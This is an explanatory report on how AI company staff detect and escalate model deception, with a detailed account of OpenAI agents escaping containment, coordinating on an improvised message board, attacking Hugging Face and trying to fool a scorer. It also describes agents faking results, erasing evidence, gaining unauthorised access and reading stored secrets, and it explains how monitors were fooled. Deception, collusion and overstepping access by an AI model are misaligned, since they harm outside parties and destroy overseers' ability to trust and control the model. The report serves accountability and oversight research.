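# Internal escalation and whistleblowing over model deception at AI companies

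## What staff see when a model deceives, and whom they can tell

Model deception is behaviour in which an AI model misleads its developers or users, for example by hiding actions, faking results or giving false reasons. It has become a practical problem for the companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google and Meta. Employees at these companies train, test and use the models before anyone else can, so they are usually the first to see signs of deception. They can raise the concern within the company or take it to someone outside, but the law protects them from dismissal only in some cases.

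Few people other than staff are in a position to notice when a model deceives. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a charity that supports employees who report AI risks. Its *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) argues that insiders are far better able than a regulator to detect these risks, because hardly anyone outside the companies understands the technology or the culture around it.

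### Deception, scheming and plain error

Deception is defined by what a model does, so an engineer can apply the term without settling whether the model has intentions in the human sense. Scheming is a narrower term for deception in the service of a goal that the developers did not intend and that the model hides from them. For example, an agent (a model that works through a long task on its own using software tools) deceives its user if it fakes a test result so that its work looks finished. It schemes if it copies itself to an outside server to avoid being shut down and reports the copy as a routine backup.

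Researchers define "scheming" differently. Annotators for *SchemeArena* (2026), a stress test for agents, must look for both a long-term goal of self-protection or gaining power and a deliberate effort to hide it, which may be as mild as presenting a grab for resources as "improving efficiency". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, used the word more loosely before a United States Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. According to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, he described scheming as models knowingly deceiving humans while pursuing other goals. An agent that hides its cheating in order to pass a test would fit Hobbhahn's description but not the *SchemeArena* one. Two colleagues can therefore agree on everything in a log and still disagree about whether to report it as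 scheming.

Models often state false things confidently by mistake, which is different from deception. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study that searched public posts for real incidents, has its raters discard confident mistakes, invented facts and garbled output unless the model appeared to fabricate something to serve a goal it was pursuing. They also discard refusals that match the developer's intent, and cases where a user pushed the model into bad behaviour with a crafted prompt, unless the model went further than the prompt did. So an invented citation in an essay is an error on most readings, but an invented log entry that covers up a skipped step is probably deception.

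*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) is a sceptical paper that compares research on scheming with the old attempts to teach apes language. It explains that calling a model a schemer means claiming that it has goals that diverge from human ones, tends to pursue them on its own, and uses subterfuge because it knows they diverge. Each claim needs its own evidence. An employee usually has a record of only one concealed action and has to infer the goal behind it.

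### Where the evidence comes from

Some of the evidence staff see comes from tests that researchers build to elicit deception. They give a model a motive and an opportunity to mislead, run the scenario many times, and count how often it does. Other people can repeat these tests. CheatBench, a related benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, measures how often models take illegitimate shortcuts, not all of which they hide. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* gives a cheating probability of 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3 and 78% for Grok. Mantas Mazeika, a co-author of the benchmark, told the outlet that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating, which suggests that these rates depend on the prompt and don't describe the models in general.

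A worse weakness of tests is that a model may recognise them. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that when Anthropic's researchers inspected the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview, they found signs that it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, though it had written nothing about it. A model may therefore behave well in a test because it suspects it is being watched. Bad behaviour in a test can also be challenged, since the scenario may have been so contrived that nothing like it would occur in real work.

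Staff can also read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers or acts, which is the closest thing they have to a statement of motive. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning to show that agents joined in while recognising that the attack lay outside their assigned tasks, which no outside log could have established.

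A chain of thought that sets out a plan to deceive is strong evidence of deception, but one without such a plan is only weak evidence of honesty, and it gets weaker as models write out less of their reasoning. METR, the nonprofit evaluator where Wijk and Cotra work, concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the most advanced models it studied early in the year could not carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down, so reading that text was likely to catch misbehaviour on hard tasks. But a short lie doesn't need long reasoning, and later evidence suggests that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable check. Asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that humans could not clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months" and cited an OpenAI model whose reasoning was partly not in English. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*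 (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, which OpenAI says was not intentional.

The remaining evidence comes from ordinary use, when a customer or a company engineer gives a model real work and finds that it has misled them. No tester gave the model a motive to deceive, so a contrived scenario can't explain the behaviour, but the conditions are uncontrolled and the records are often sparse. Incident counts are also hard to interpret. Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* relays a September 2026 Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic, OpenAI and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in testing and real use. That total combines attempts to evade monitors, escapes from test environments and other misbehaviour, and OpenAI said its review would take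 months.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The most careful public collection of such cases came from METR in May 2026. For its Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used those models themselves. The assessment covered February and March 2026. Part of it was a catalogue of incidents in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, and METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* sets out where the 44 cases came from:

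| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own capability tests on models the companies shared | 18 |
| Public documents: 21 from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it issues with new models), 3 from an OpenAI blog post | 24 |
| Companies in the assessment, anonymously | 2 |

METR left out every test designed to elicit misaligned behaviour. The 18 cases from its own work arose while it was measuring what the models could do. METR had found more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating and picked the most interesting after a quick review. For the public cases, it had an AI agent search documents for incidents with enough detail to assess, and it believes most of these occurred in real use.

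METR scored each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and for deception (the steps it took to avoid detection), and ranked the behaviour in four tiers by the level of oversight needed to catch or stop it. In 25 of the 44 incidents the agent did both. In 5, it took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR's examples of concealment include lying to users, discouraging them from investigating a falsehood, erasing evidence, and choosing methods that lowered the risk of getting caught. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* also lists fabricating results. In none of the 44 incidents did an agent take effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from its transcripts or other logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all if it was in place.

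A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, the human equivalent of a chain of thought.

METR found overall that agents facing hard tasks "routinely" took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete the work or appear to complete it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power. The catalogue therefore documents a good deal of deception but little or no scheming, as *SchemeArena* defines it.

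The figures cannot be used to rank companies or estimate how often such incidents happen. Nearly half the cases come from Anthropic's system cards, most likely because Anthropic writes up such behaviour in detail. An Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, also placed the incidents within each tier. METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. Some employees at these companies could help fill that gap.

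### Whom an employee can tell

Escalation means passing a concern upward inside a company to someone with the power to act on it. Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone inside or outside the organisation, whether through the usual chain of command or around it. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a standard scholarly definition, which covers current and former members of an organisation who disclose "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" to those who may be able to act.

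The two overlap. An engineer who shows a suspicious transcript to a team lead escalates. If the lead shelves it and the engineer sends the same transcript to the board, that is whistleblowing, although nothing has left the building. These are the possible recipients, roughly from nearest to furthest:

- A manager can check the finding, assign people to it and decide whether to pass it on.
- A safety team can try to reproduce the behaviour, judge its severity and recommend changes to training or monitoring.
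- An advisory group, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, can review evidence on severe risks and advise the leadership.
- The chief executive can pause training, delay a release or reject the advice.
- The board can question the chief executive and, in the last resort, replace that person; at OpenAI a Safety and Security Committee of the board oversees safety decisions.
- An outside evaluator, such as METR or Apollo Research, can test the model or investigate an incident, within the terms the company has agreed.
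- A regulator can demand information, investigate and seek penalties where a statute gives it the power.
- A legislature can hold hearings, call witnesses and write new law.
- The press can publish the concern and shield the source's name, but it cannot compel the company to do anything.

The more distant recipients of staff concerns, such as lawmakers and the press, depend on one another. Josh Hawley, chairman of the Senate subcommittee that heard Hobbhahn, told the hearing that it had invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who declined to appear. In November 2026 staff concerns reached lawmakers through a news scoop. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources on the widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased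 AI models* summarises the claims, including that advanced internal systems gave deceptive explanations meant to satisfy human monitors. Representative Greg Casar responded that Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. The sources were anonymous and the models unreleased, so readers could not check the claim about deception.

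### Why this evidence is hard to report

Most of what staff see is ambiguous. In the summer of 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, ran agents that contacted real people with malicious files and planted hidden instructions to manipulate AI coding systems. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, and that some prompts contained configuration mistakes. Yet in some runs the agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have finished the task as intended. Someone who reports such a run must expect to be told that the set-up caused the behaviour, which will sometimes be true.

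One employee seldom has the resources to settle whether a model deceived people. METR wants investigators of serious incidents to establish which models were involved and under what conditions, whether the agents actively deceived people, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that this means rerunning the models, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data, which could take weeks or months. An employee who waits for that level of proof before reporting a concern may well not report it until after the model's release.

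The evidence is also confidential. An outsider cannot run an unreleased model to check a claim about it, and companies guard the raw reasoning closely. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI cited intellectual property and allowed thirty verbatim snippets of chain of thought in the public report. The private version had contained over 100, and Wijk and colleagues had to paraphrase others. Anthropic's terms for a different review went further. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that the company could veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed no conclusions. They had worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Evaluators negotiate such terms in advance, but an employee who copies a transcript for a journalist has no such agreement and may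 give the company a lawful reason for dismissal.

Deception by a model usually shows a danger rather than a breach of law, so legal protection may not cover staff who report it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that existing protections tend to apply when a whistleblower reports on an appropriate topic and follows the set procedure. Under most statutes, that topic is a violation. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal research institute LawAI, identifies section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code as the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI companies. It bars employers from retaliating against workers who report a violation of any law or regulation, internally or to the government, but it does not cover reports of serious public safety risks that violate no existing law. AIWI notes that only a few states also protect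 reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health and safety".

When a model lies to its engineers during an internal test, usually neither the model nor the company that trained it has broken the law. That can change once people outside the company are affected. On 29 September 2026 a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law over the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI calls the suit meritless. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told Liu that existing laws may apply but that "a lot of confusing case law" lies ahead. An employee has to judge whether a law applies before speaking up.

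The narrow rule, which protects only reports of lawbreaking, has some merit. A court can check a reported violation against a statute, but danger is a matter of judgment, and a company could reasonably worry that staff would claim protection in any dispute over a release. LawAI argues, however, that law often lags far behind new technology. When the file-sharing service Napster appeared in 1999, for example, it was not immediately clear whether its practices were illegal. With AI, this delay comes when a warning would be most useful. California's SB 53 narrows the gap slightly by requiring developers to report some cases of model deception to the state.

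## How the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack moved inside OpenAI

OpenAI staff saw agents breaking the limits of their environment more than six weeks before OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Most of what the public knows about those early signs comes from two documents OpenAI published on 26 August: a technical report on the incident and a shorter account for general readers, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

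The attack grew out of ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures hacking ability by having a model break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it applies to public products to measure the most its models could do. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

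Wijk and colleagues, who investigated for METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, found that the agents soon learned to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. The agents believed that the scorer would read a record of their work and fail them for this. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check. OpenAI found that the agents discussed their deceptions openly in their chains of thought, and it saw little evidence that they also tried to mislead human reviewers.

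### Late May: a team sees the message board

On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note on an internal service that agents use to install software packages, asking other agents for a missing file. Others began to reply and post their own notes. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet. Around that time an internal team observed unauthorized internet access and an agent using the improvised message board.

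OpenAI does not name the team, explain how the team classified what it saw, or say whether the team told anyone. Whoever ran the training could presumably have halted it, but OpenAI does not say who that was. It discloses only that, after those six weeks, the leaders who handled a related incident in July did not know about the board.

Training continued, and the research model that drove the attack, which OpenAI never intended to release, trained while the board and the internet access were available. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind this model and found that serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply as training progressed, and that the model had sometimes earned rewards for tampering with its environment. OpenAI thinks this history probably made a message board a more obvious option for the agents in July. A halt in late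 May might therefore have changed the model as well as closed a gap in one service.

### 27 June: an alert, and a decision to carry on

On 27 June a cybersecurity monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a search for open connections on other machines, inside the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

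These staff had an accurate description of the behaviour, so their advice is the hardest decision in the case to explain. OpenAI gives no reason for it. A likely one is that hacking is expected in a hacking test, so a port sweep can look normal. That would not explain the message board, since the agents were supposed to be working separately. The staff may also have underestimated how far the agents had got. Agents had gained administrator access to the package service the day before, but responders found evidence of this only on 5 July.

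OpenAI's statement that staff "advised" against stopping does not make clear who had the final say. Eight days later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board.

### 5 July: a security incident

Heavy traffic from the agents knocked out the package service late on 4 July. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, and this time responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, reported a flaw to the vendor and brought up a rebuilt version early on 6 July. The rebuild also wiped the message board as a side effect.

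This time OpenAI did pause a number of evaluations while it investigated, it told Wijk and colleagues. It approved a restart on 7 July. The leaders in charge knew that agents had broken into a service but not that the agents had cooperated to do it, so they had little reason to ask whether the agents would try again once the flaw was fixed.

Agents were back on the internet less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online. Nobody at OpenAI noticed what The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described as a second undetected breakout.

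### 8–20 July: Hugging Face finds the attack first

Agents set up a new board on 8 July. About 1,200 used it, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which peaked between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own commands on 41 of the company's servers and copied four private code repositories. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an unidentified outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

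Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data.

OpenAI discovered its part in the attack because its agents went on to break into the company's own systems. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity connected with the package service. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In between, agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them during its own clean-up. The two companies realised they were investigating the same attack, and OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

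OpenAI took longer to stop the model. It had shut down the known workloads using that family of models by 23 July, ended all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and found another version still running on 29 July.

### Did staff mistake misbehaviour for a security fault?

OpenAI says staff classified the early signs as weaknesses in a service and missed what they revealed about the models. The company writes that such behaviour does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", and that nobody had yet understood what the board meant for containment or alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend).

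The way staff handled the July incident supports this. Their response consisted of security work on the package service, and they resumed tests as soon as it was done. Even after OpenAI knew about the attack on Hugging Face, its first announcement (OpenAI, 2026) called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" and described models fixated on finding test solutions, though it also mentioned a need for stronger alignment. By 26 August the company was calling the same events misaligned behaviour and a "warning shot" about loss of control.

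Classification is a weaker explanation for the other two dates. In late May the team saw the behaviour itself, with agents posting messages and going online, and in June the responders had also identified the board. Even viewed only as a security problem, this was reason enough to stop the run, because test agents were moving through the company's network without authorisation. Calling the problem misalignment would have helped only if that label had led to a different response.

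### Did the signs lack a route to someone who could act?

OpenAI concedes that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs of misalignment contributed to the incident. It already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The additions it now promises include a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, the teams that must respond, and clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve a restart. The existing plan therefore probably hadn't settled these points. If it had, the people who handled the July incident would probably have known about the late-May observation and might have delayed the restart.

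But the evidence reached people who had a say in whether to stop a run. On-call staff considered stopping in June and advised against it, and OpenAI paused evaluations in July and then restarted them. The company describes the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee as reviewing the response to the attack, but mentions no role for either in the earlier decisions.

A report from September suggests that a concern could also reach senior executives without prompting action. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces a summary of a New York Times investigation. Months before the attack, two employees emailed senior executives, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.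 The reporters saw the messages. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said no new security measures followed.

The emails were about gaps in monitoring, so they do not show that executives knew of the message board. They match OpenAI's later admission that its chain-of-thought monitors were not running on the evaluations involved in the incident. A better escalation rule would not have helped these two employees, because they had already reached people with the power to act.

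David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency until he resigned, blames the company's culture. In an Atlantic essay, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, he argues that OpenAI fixes problems only once they emerge. If he is right, new rules will depend on staff who work to the same launch dates as before. But this is one former employee's judgment, and the June decision could also have been an ordinary mistake by people on call.

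### What OpenAI says it changed

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training by reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good results) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, the requirement covers all tool use, including everyday use inside the company. The monitors check for problems including deception, cheating and attempts to get around safeguards, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting one.

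The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof applied on 27 June, when the run continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous enough to stop. If the new rule had covered that day's alert, the on-call staff would have had to pause the run, because the alert was genuine.

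The revised response plan also covers misbehaviour that employees notice themselves, so a team that saw what the late-May team saw should have a set path for reporting it. Proposed triggers include attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The plan will also specify who decides when to notify affected outsiders. Much of this was unfinished in August, including the severity levels and a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page. Robinson cites a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent.

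OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about what they were doing. But OpenAI used hindsight to make the monitors better at catching this type of behaviour, and METR and Redwood had no mandate to check the fixes. An alert a day before the breach would also have come weeks after people at OpenAI first saw the message board, and better detection does little when staff have already seen a warning sign and not passed it on.

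### What METR and Redwood could examine

METR and Redwood agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July. The three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because the company invited them back twice when questions remained. They spoke to nine researchers and received about 1.2 million entries from the message board. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

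The agreement set seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added: whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The terms divided the incident as follows:

| Within the agreed scope | Outside it |
|---|---|
| What the agents did between 26 June and 13 July, how they reasoned and how they collaborated | What agents did in training in May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July |
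| Which models took part and what instructions they had | How the behaviour arose in training, and whether it belonged to a wider pattern |
| Whether the agents concealed their actions, and whether the benchmark contributed | Whether OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its planned fixes were adequate |

None of the questions concerned OpenAI's staff. The June alert and the July security incident fell within the agreed dates, but the investigators' brief did not cover who knew about them or why the tests continued. Nearly all the data they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. Apart from the emails that The New York Times saw, OpenAI is the only source on how the warnings moved inside the company.

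The investigators had little time even for the questions in scope. They began with about 285 transcripts and received a much larger set only for their third visit, which changed their understanding of what the agents were trying to do. They could not run the main model. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read by hand, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Wijk called this analysis "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning, according to a New York Times article reprinted by The Indian Express. The investigators stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their choices in editing and negotiating redactions.

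Critics credit OpenAI with letting in outside investigators but object to the control it kept over the investigation. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, argue that OpenAI had a great deal at stake, yet chose the investigators and decided what they saw. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, told The New York Times that the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems was probably more important for judging the severity of the incident, but Redwood's own researcher had no mandate to study it. Ajeya Cotra of METR called for rules that apply to every company, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

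OpenAI replies that the collaboration sets an important precedent and that it will use the experience to better support future investigations. It had no legal obligation to let anyone publish an independent account of the agents' reasoning, and the investigators describe its researchers as forthcoming. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since dismissed Tomek Korbak, its technical contact with METR, for reasons he disputes.

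OpenAI's own documents have gaps too. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the technical report omits the prompt the agents received. Wijk and colleagues partly fill that gap by reporting that the agents were instructed to use only the intended flaw, so nobody had asked them to cheat. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the technical report contains almost no verbatim reasoning from the models and none from employees. OpenAI's shorter account does quote the models, but neither document explains what the on-call staff were thinking on 27 June. The two also differ on how far the company was at fault. In one, OpenAI writes that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the other that they "should have".

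### Related incidents came out late

The first announcement, on 21 July, described a single attack. A week later OpenAI added that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other evaluations. It said it had found nothing else as severe. Around the same time Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had discovered other cases of agents escaping containment. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Finds Evidence It Failed to Monitor Other A.I. Agents* quotes the Reuters passage.

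At a security conference on 5 August, OpenAI staff described the message boards. The press, including the Inquirer, then reported that staff had not noticed the agents' activity for weeks. The 26 August documents showed that a team had seen some of it in late May. Until those documents came out, outsiders had reason to think that OpenAI's main failure was in detection, and they could not have known to ask why the team's observation had not led to action.

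Outsiders found some of the remaining traces. Fortune (2026) reported in September that researchers had discovered nearly 30 edits that agents had made between May and July to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. Other researchers found more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites, where agents had been coordinating on a task about cancer statistics in Iowa. By early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' actions, according to a Guardian report retold in MK's *Руководитель службы безопасности ушел из-за проблем с ИИ* (2026), and its review was continuing.

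These later findings do not prove that the July statement was false. It concerned misused accounts and the severity of the attack, whereas an organisation might receive a notice for something much more minor. Searching months of records also takes time. Still, the public learned the extent of the activity gradually, and the company could largely decide when to release each finding. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, told The New York Times that he could not be sure the incident was unprecedented, because companies still report such events voluntarily.

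In late August the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other state attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). State investigators may learn from those documents what the late-May team wrote down and whom it told.

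## Who can stop a model: safety teams, chief executives and boards

The staff on call at OpenAI in June 2026 could have halted one test run, but more senior people decide whether to hold back a whole model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) each set out how they make that decision in a safety framework, the company's published rules on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. All three deal mainly with what a model can do, such as help someone build a weapon, and deception fits into them awkwardly.

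### The right to advise and the right to veto

Someone with a right to advise can warn that a model is unsafe, but the person in charge can release it anyway. Someone with a right to veto can block the release, because the company needs that person's consent to go ahead. The release therefore has to wait for a veto holder who is slow or on holiday, but not for an adviser.

Company boards can usually reverse executives' decisions, but those decisions stand until the directors act. To stop a release, the board therefore has to hear about a finding and understand it before the model is released.

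There are decent arguments for letting safety staff advise but not veto. One person then answers for the outcome, and urgent decisions don't stall in a committee. A veto would give executives a reason to fill the safety team with agreeable people. But a chief executive also answers for revenue and launch dates. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI put launch dates ahead of two employees' warning about monitoring.

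### How a finding becomes a decision at OpenAI

OpenAI published a trial version of its framework in December 2023. In it, OpenAI created the Safety Advisory Group, which draws on expertise from across the company. The version in force when the Hugging Face attack happened was OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025. It works as follows:

1. Before a major release, staff test the model for dangerous abilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. They put the results, and anything odd they noticed, into a Capabilities Report.
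2. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and decides whether the model has reached a "High" threshold, where it makes known routes to severe harm significantly worse, or a "Critical" one, where it opens up a route with no precedent. It can also ask for deeper tests.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff describe the planned protections in a Safeguards Report. The group then recommends releasing the model, testing the protections further, or strengthening them.
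4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse it.

The advisory group has no veto. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms, and the chair makes its final decisions. OpenAI specifies that the group cannot "filibuster", so the leadership can decide without it.

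The rules include an urgent route for when staff suddenly learn something alarming about a model. The company can ask the group to handle the report quickly, and the chair should coordinate an immediate response with the leadership. Under the 2023 version, the company's preparedness team also ran safety drills. In 2025 OpenAI put less emphasis on these and favoured continuous adversarial testing. A drill can show whether people know who may stop a run, though nobody can know whether one would have changed the on-call advice of 27 June.

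In July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left, and Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reports that the safety department now answers to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that merging safety with research would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development. That may be right, but it also puts the safety staff under someone who has research to deliver. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in the same month, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

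### Deception in OpenAI's rules

A finding that a model deceives people does not start this procedure by itself. OpenAI puts deception in a "research category" called Undermining Safeguards, together with colluding with monitoring models and sabotaging safety code. OpenAI studies the risks in its research categories but has not set thresholds for them. Deception has a formal consequence only if the same model has also reached High or Critical in one of the three main areas, in which case OpenAI must show that its safeguards would hold despite the deception.

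Deception also counts as evidence in the Safeguards Report. OpenAI can argue that a model won't cause severe harm on its own initiative by showing that it applies human values consistently, with minimal signs of deception or scheming. A model that lies to its developers weakens that argument. But OpenAI can make other arguments, for example that monitors would catch the model or that it has no access to anything dangerous. An employee with a damning transcript may therefore find that colleagues accept that the model lied and still recommend release.

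The threshold for harm is also high. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most of the deception METR catalogued falls far short of that.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, deals with deception more directly. OpenAI wrote it in response to California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers risks of at least 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, and it has three tiers for loss of control over a model. A model in the middle tier can reliably evade detection, including by staff reading its chain of thought. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI must reduce it before releasing the model. The tiers, which OpenAI calls exploratory, measure how well a model could deceive, so a model that staff catch lying clumsily might not reach the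 middle tier.

The same document lists "employee escalation" among the ways an AI safety incident can come to light. An employee's report can therefore open an incident investigation even when it is not grounds for reviewing a release. The incident rules provide for notifying internal teams and, where the law requires it, outside authorities, but do not mention notifying the board.

Another gap concerns models that never reach customers. The Preparedness Framework covers agents that OpenAI uses only internally if they are a substantial advance on earlier systems, and the advisory group settles unclear cases. The research model behind the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release, so whether it needed a review before the tests depended on how someone interpreted that clause.

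### What OpenAI's board can do

OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left that September, when OpenAI turned it into an independent oversight committee. The company promised that its leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee, with the full board, could delay a release until it was satisfied. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) again described the committee as overseeing major releases.

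The attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, strengthened the committee in October 2025 as a condition of not opposing the company's restructuring. The committee can now require safety measures, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own thresholds would permit the release. This power comes closest to a veto, and it is broad enough to cover deception that crosses no threshold. But releases do not need the committee's consent, so it has to intervene to stop one.

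The Preparedness Framework gives the committee "visibility into processes" and lets it require reports from the company's leadership. The advisory group sends its recommendations to the leadership and has no duty to send them to the committee. The directors therefore depend largely for information on the people whose decisions they may need to reverse.

### The rewrite OpenAI promised in August 2026

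In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, links the rewrite to the company's next model, Astra, which was nearing the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that much of the document dated from 2023 and that OpenAI denied it was only reacting to the Hugging Face breach.

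The rewrite mattered because the 2025 text requires OpenAI, at the Critical threshold, to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached it, and rollout to selected customers began two days later. The posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* page include no new framework.

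OpenAI can argue that it met the rule another way, since *Path to Astra* describes the safeguards it thinks a Critical model needs. A stricter reader would object that the company wrote this standard for a model it was about to release. Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership decides whether the rule was met, unless the board intervenes.

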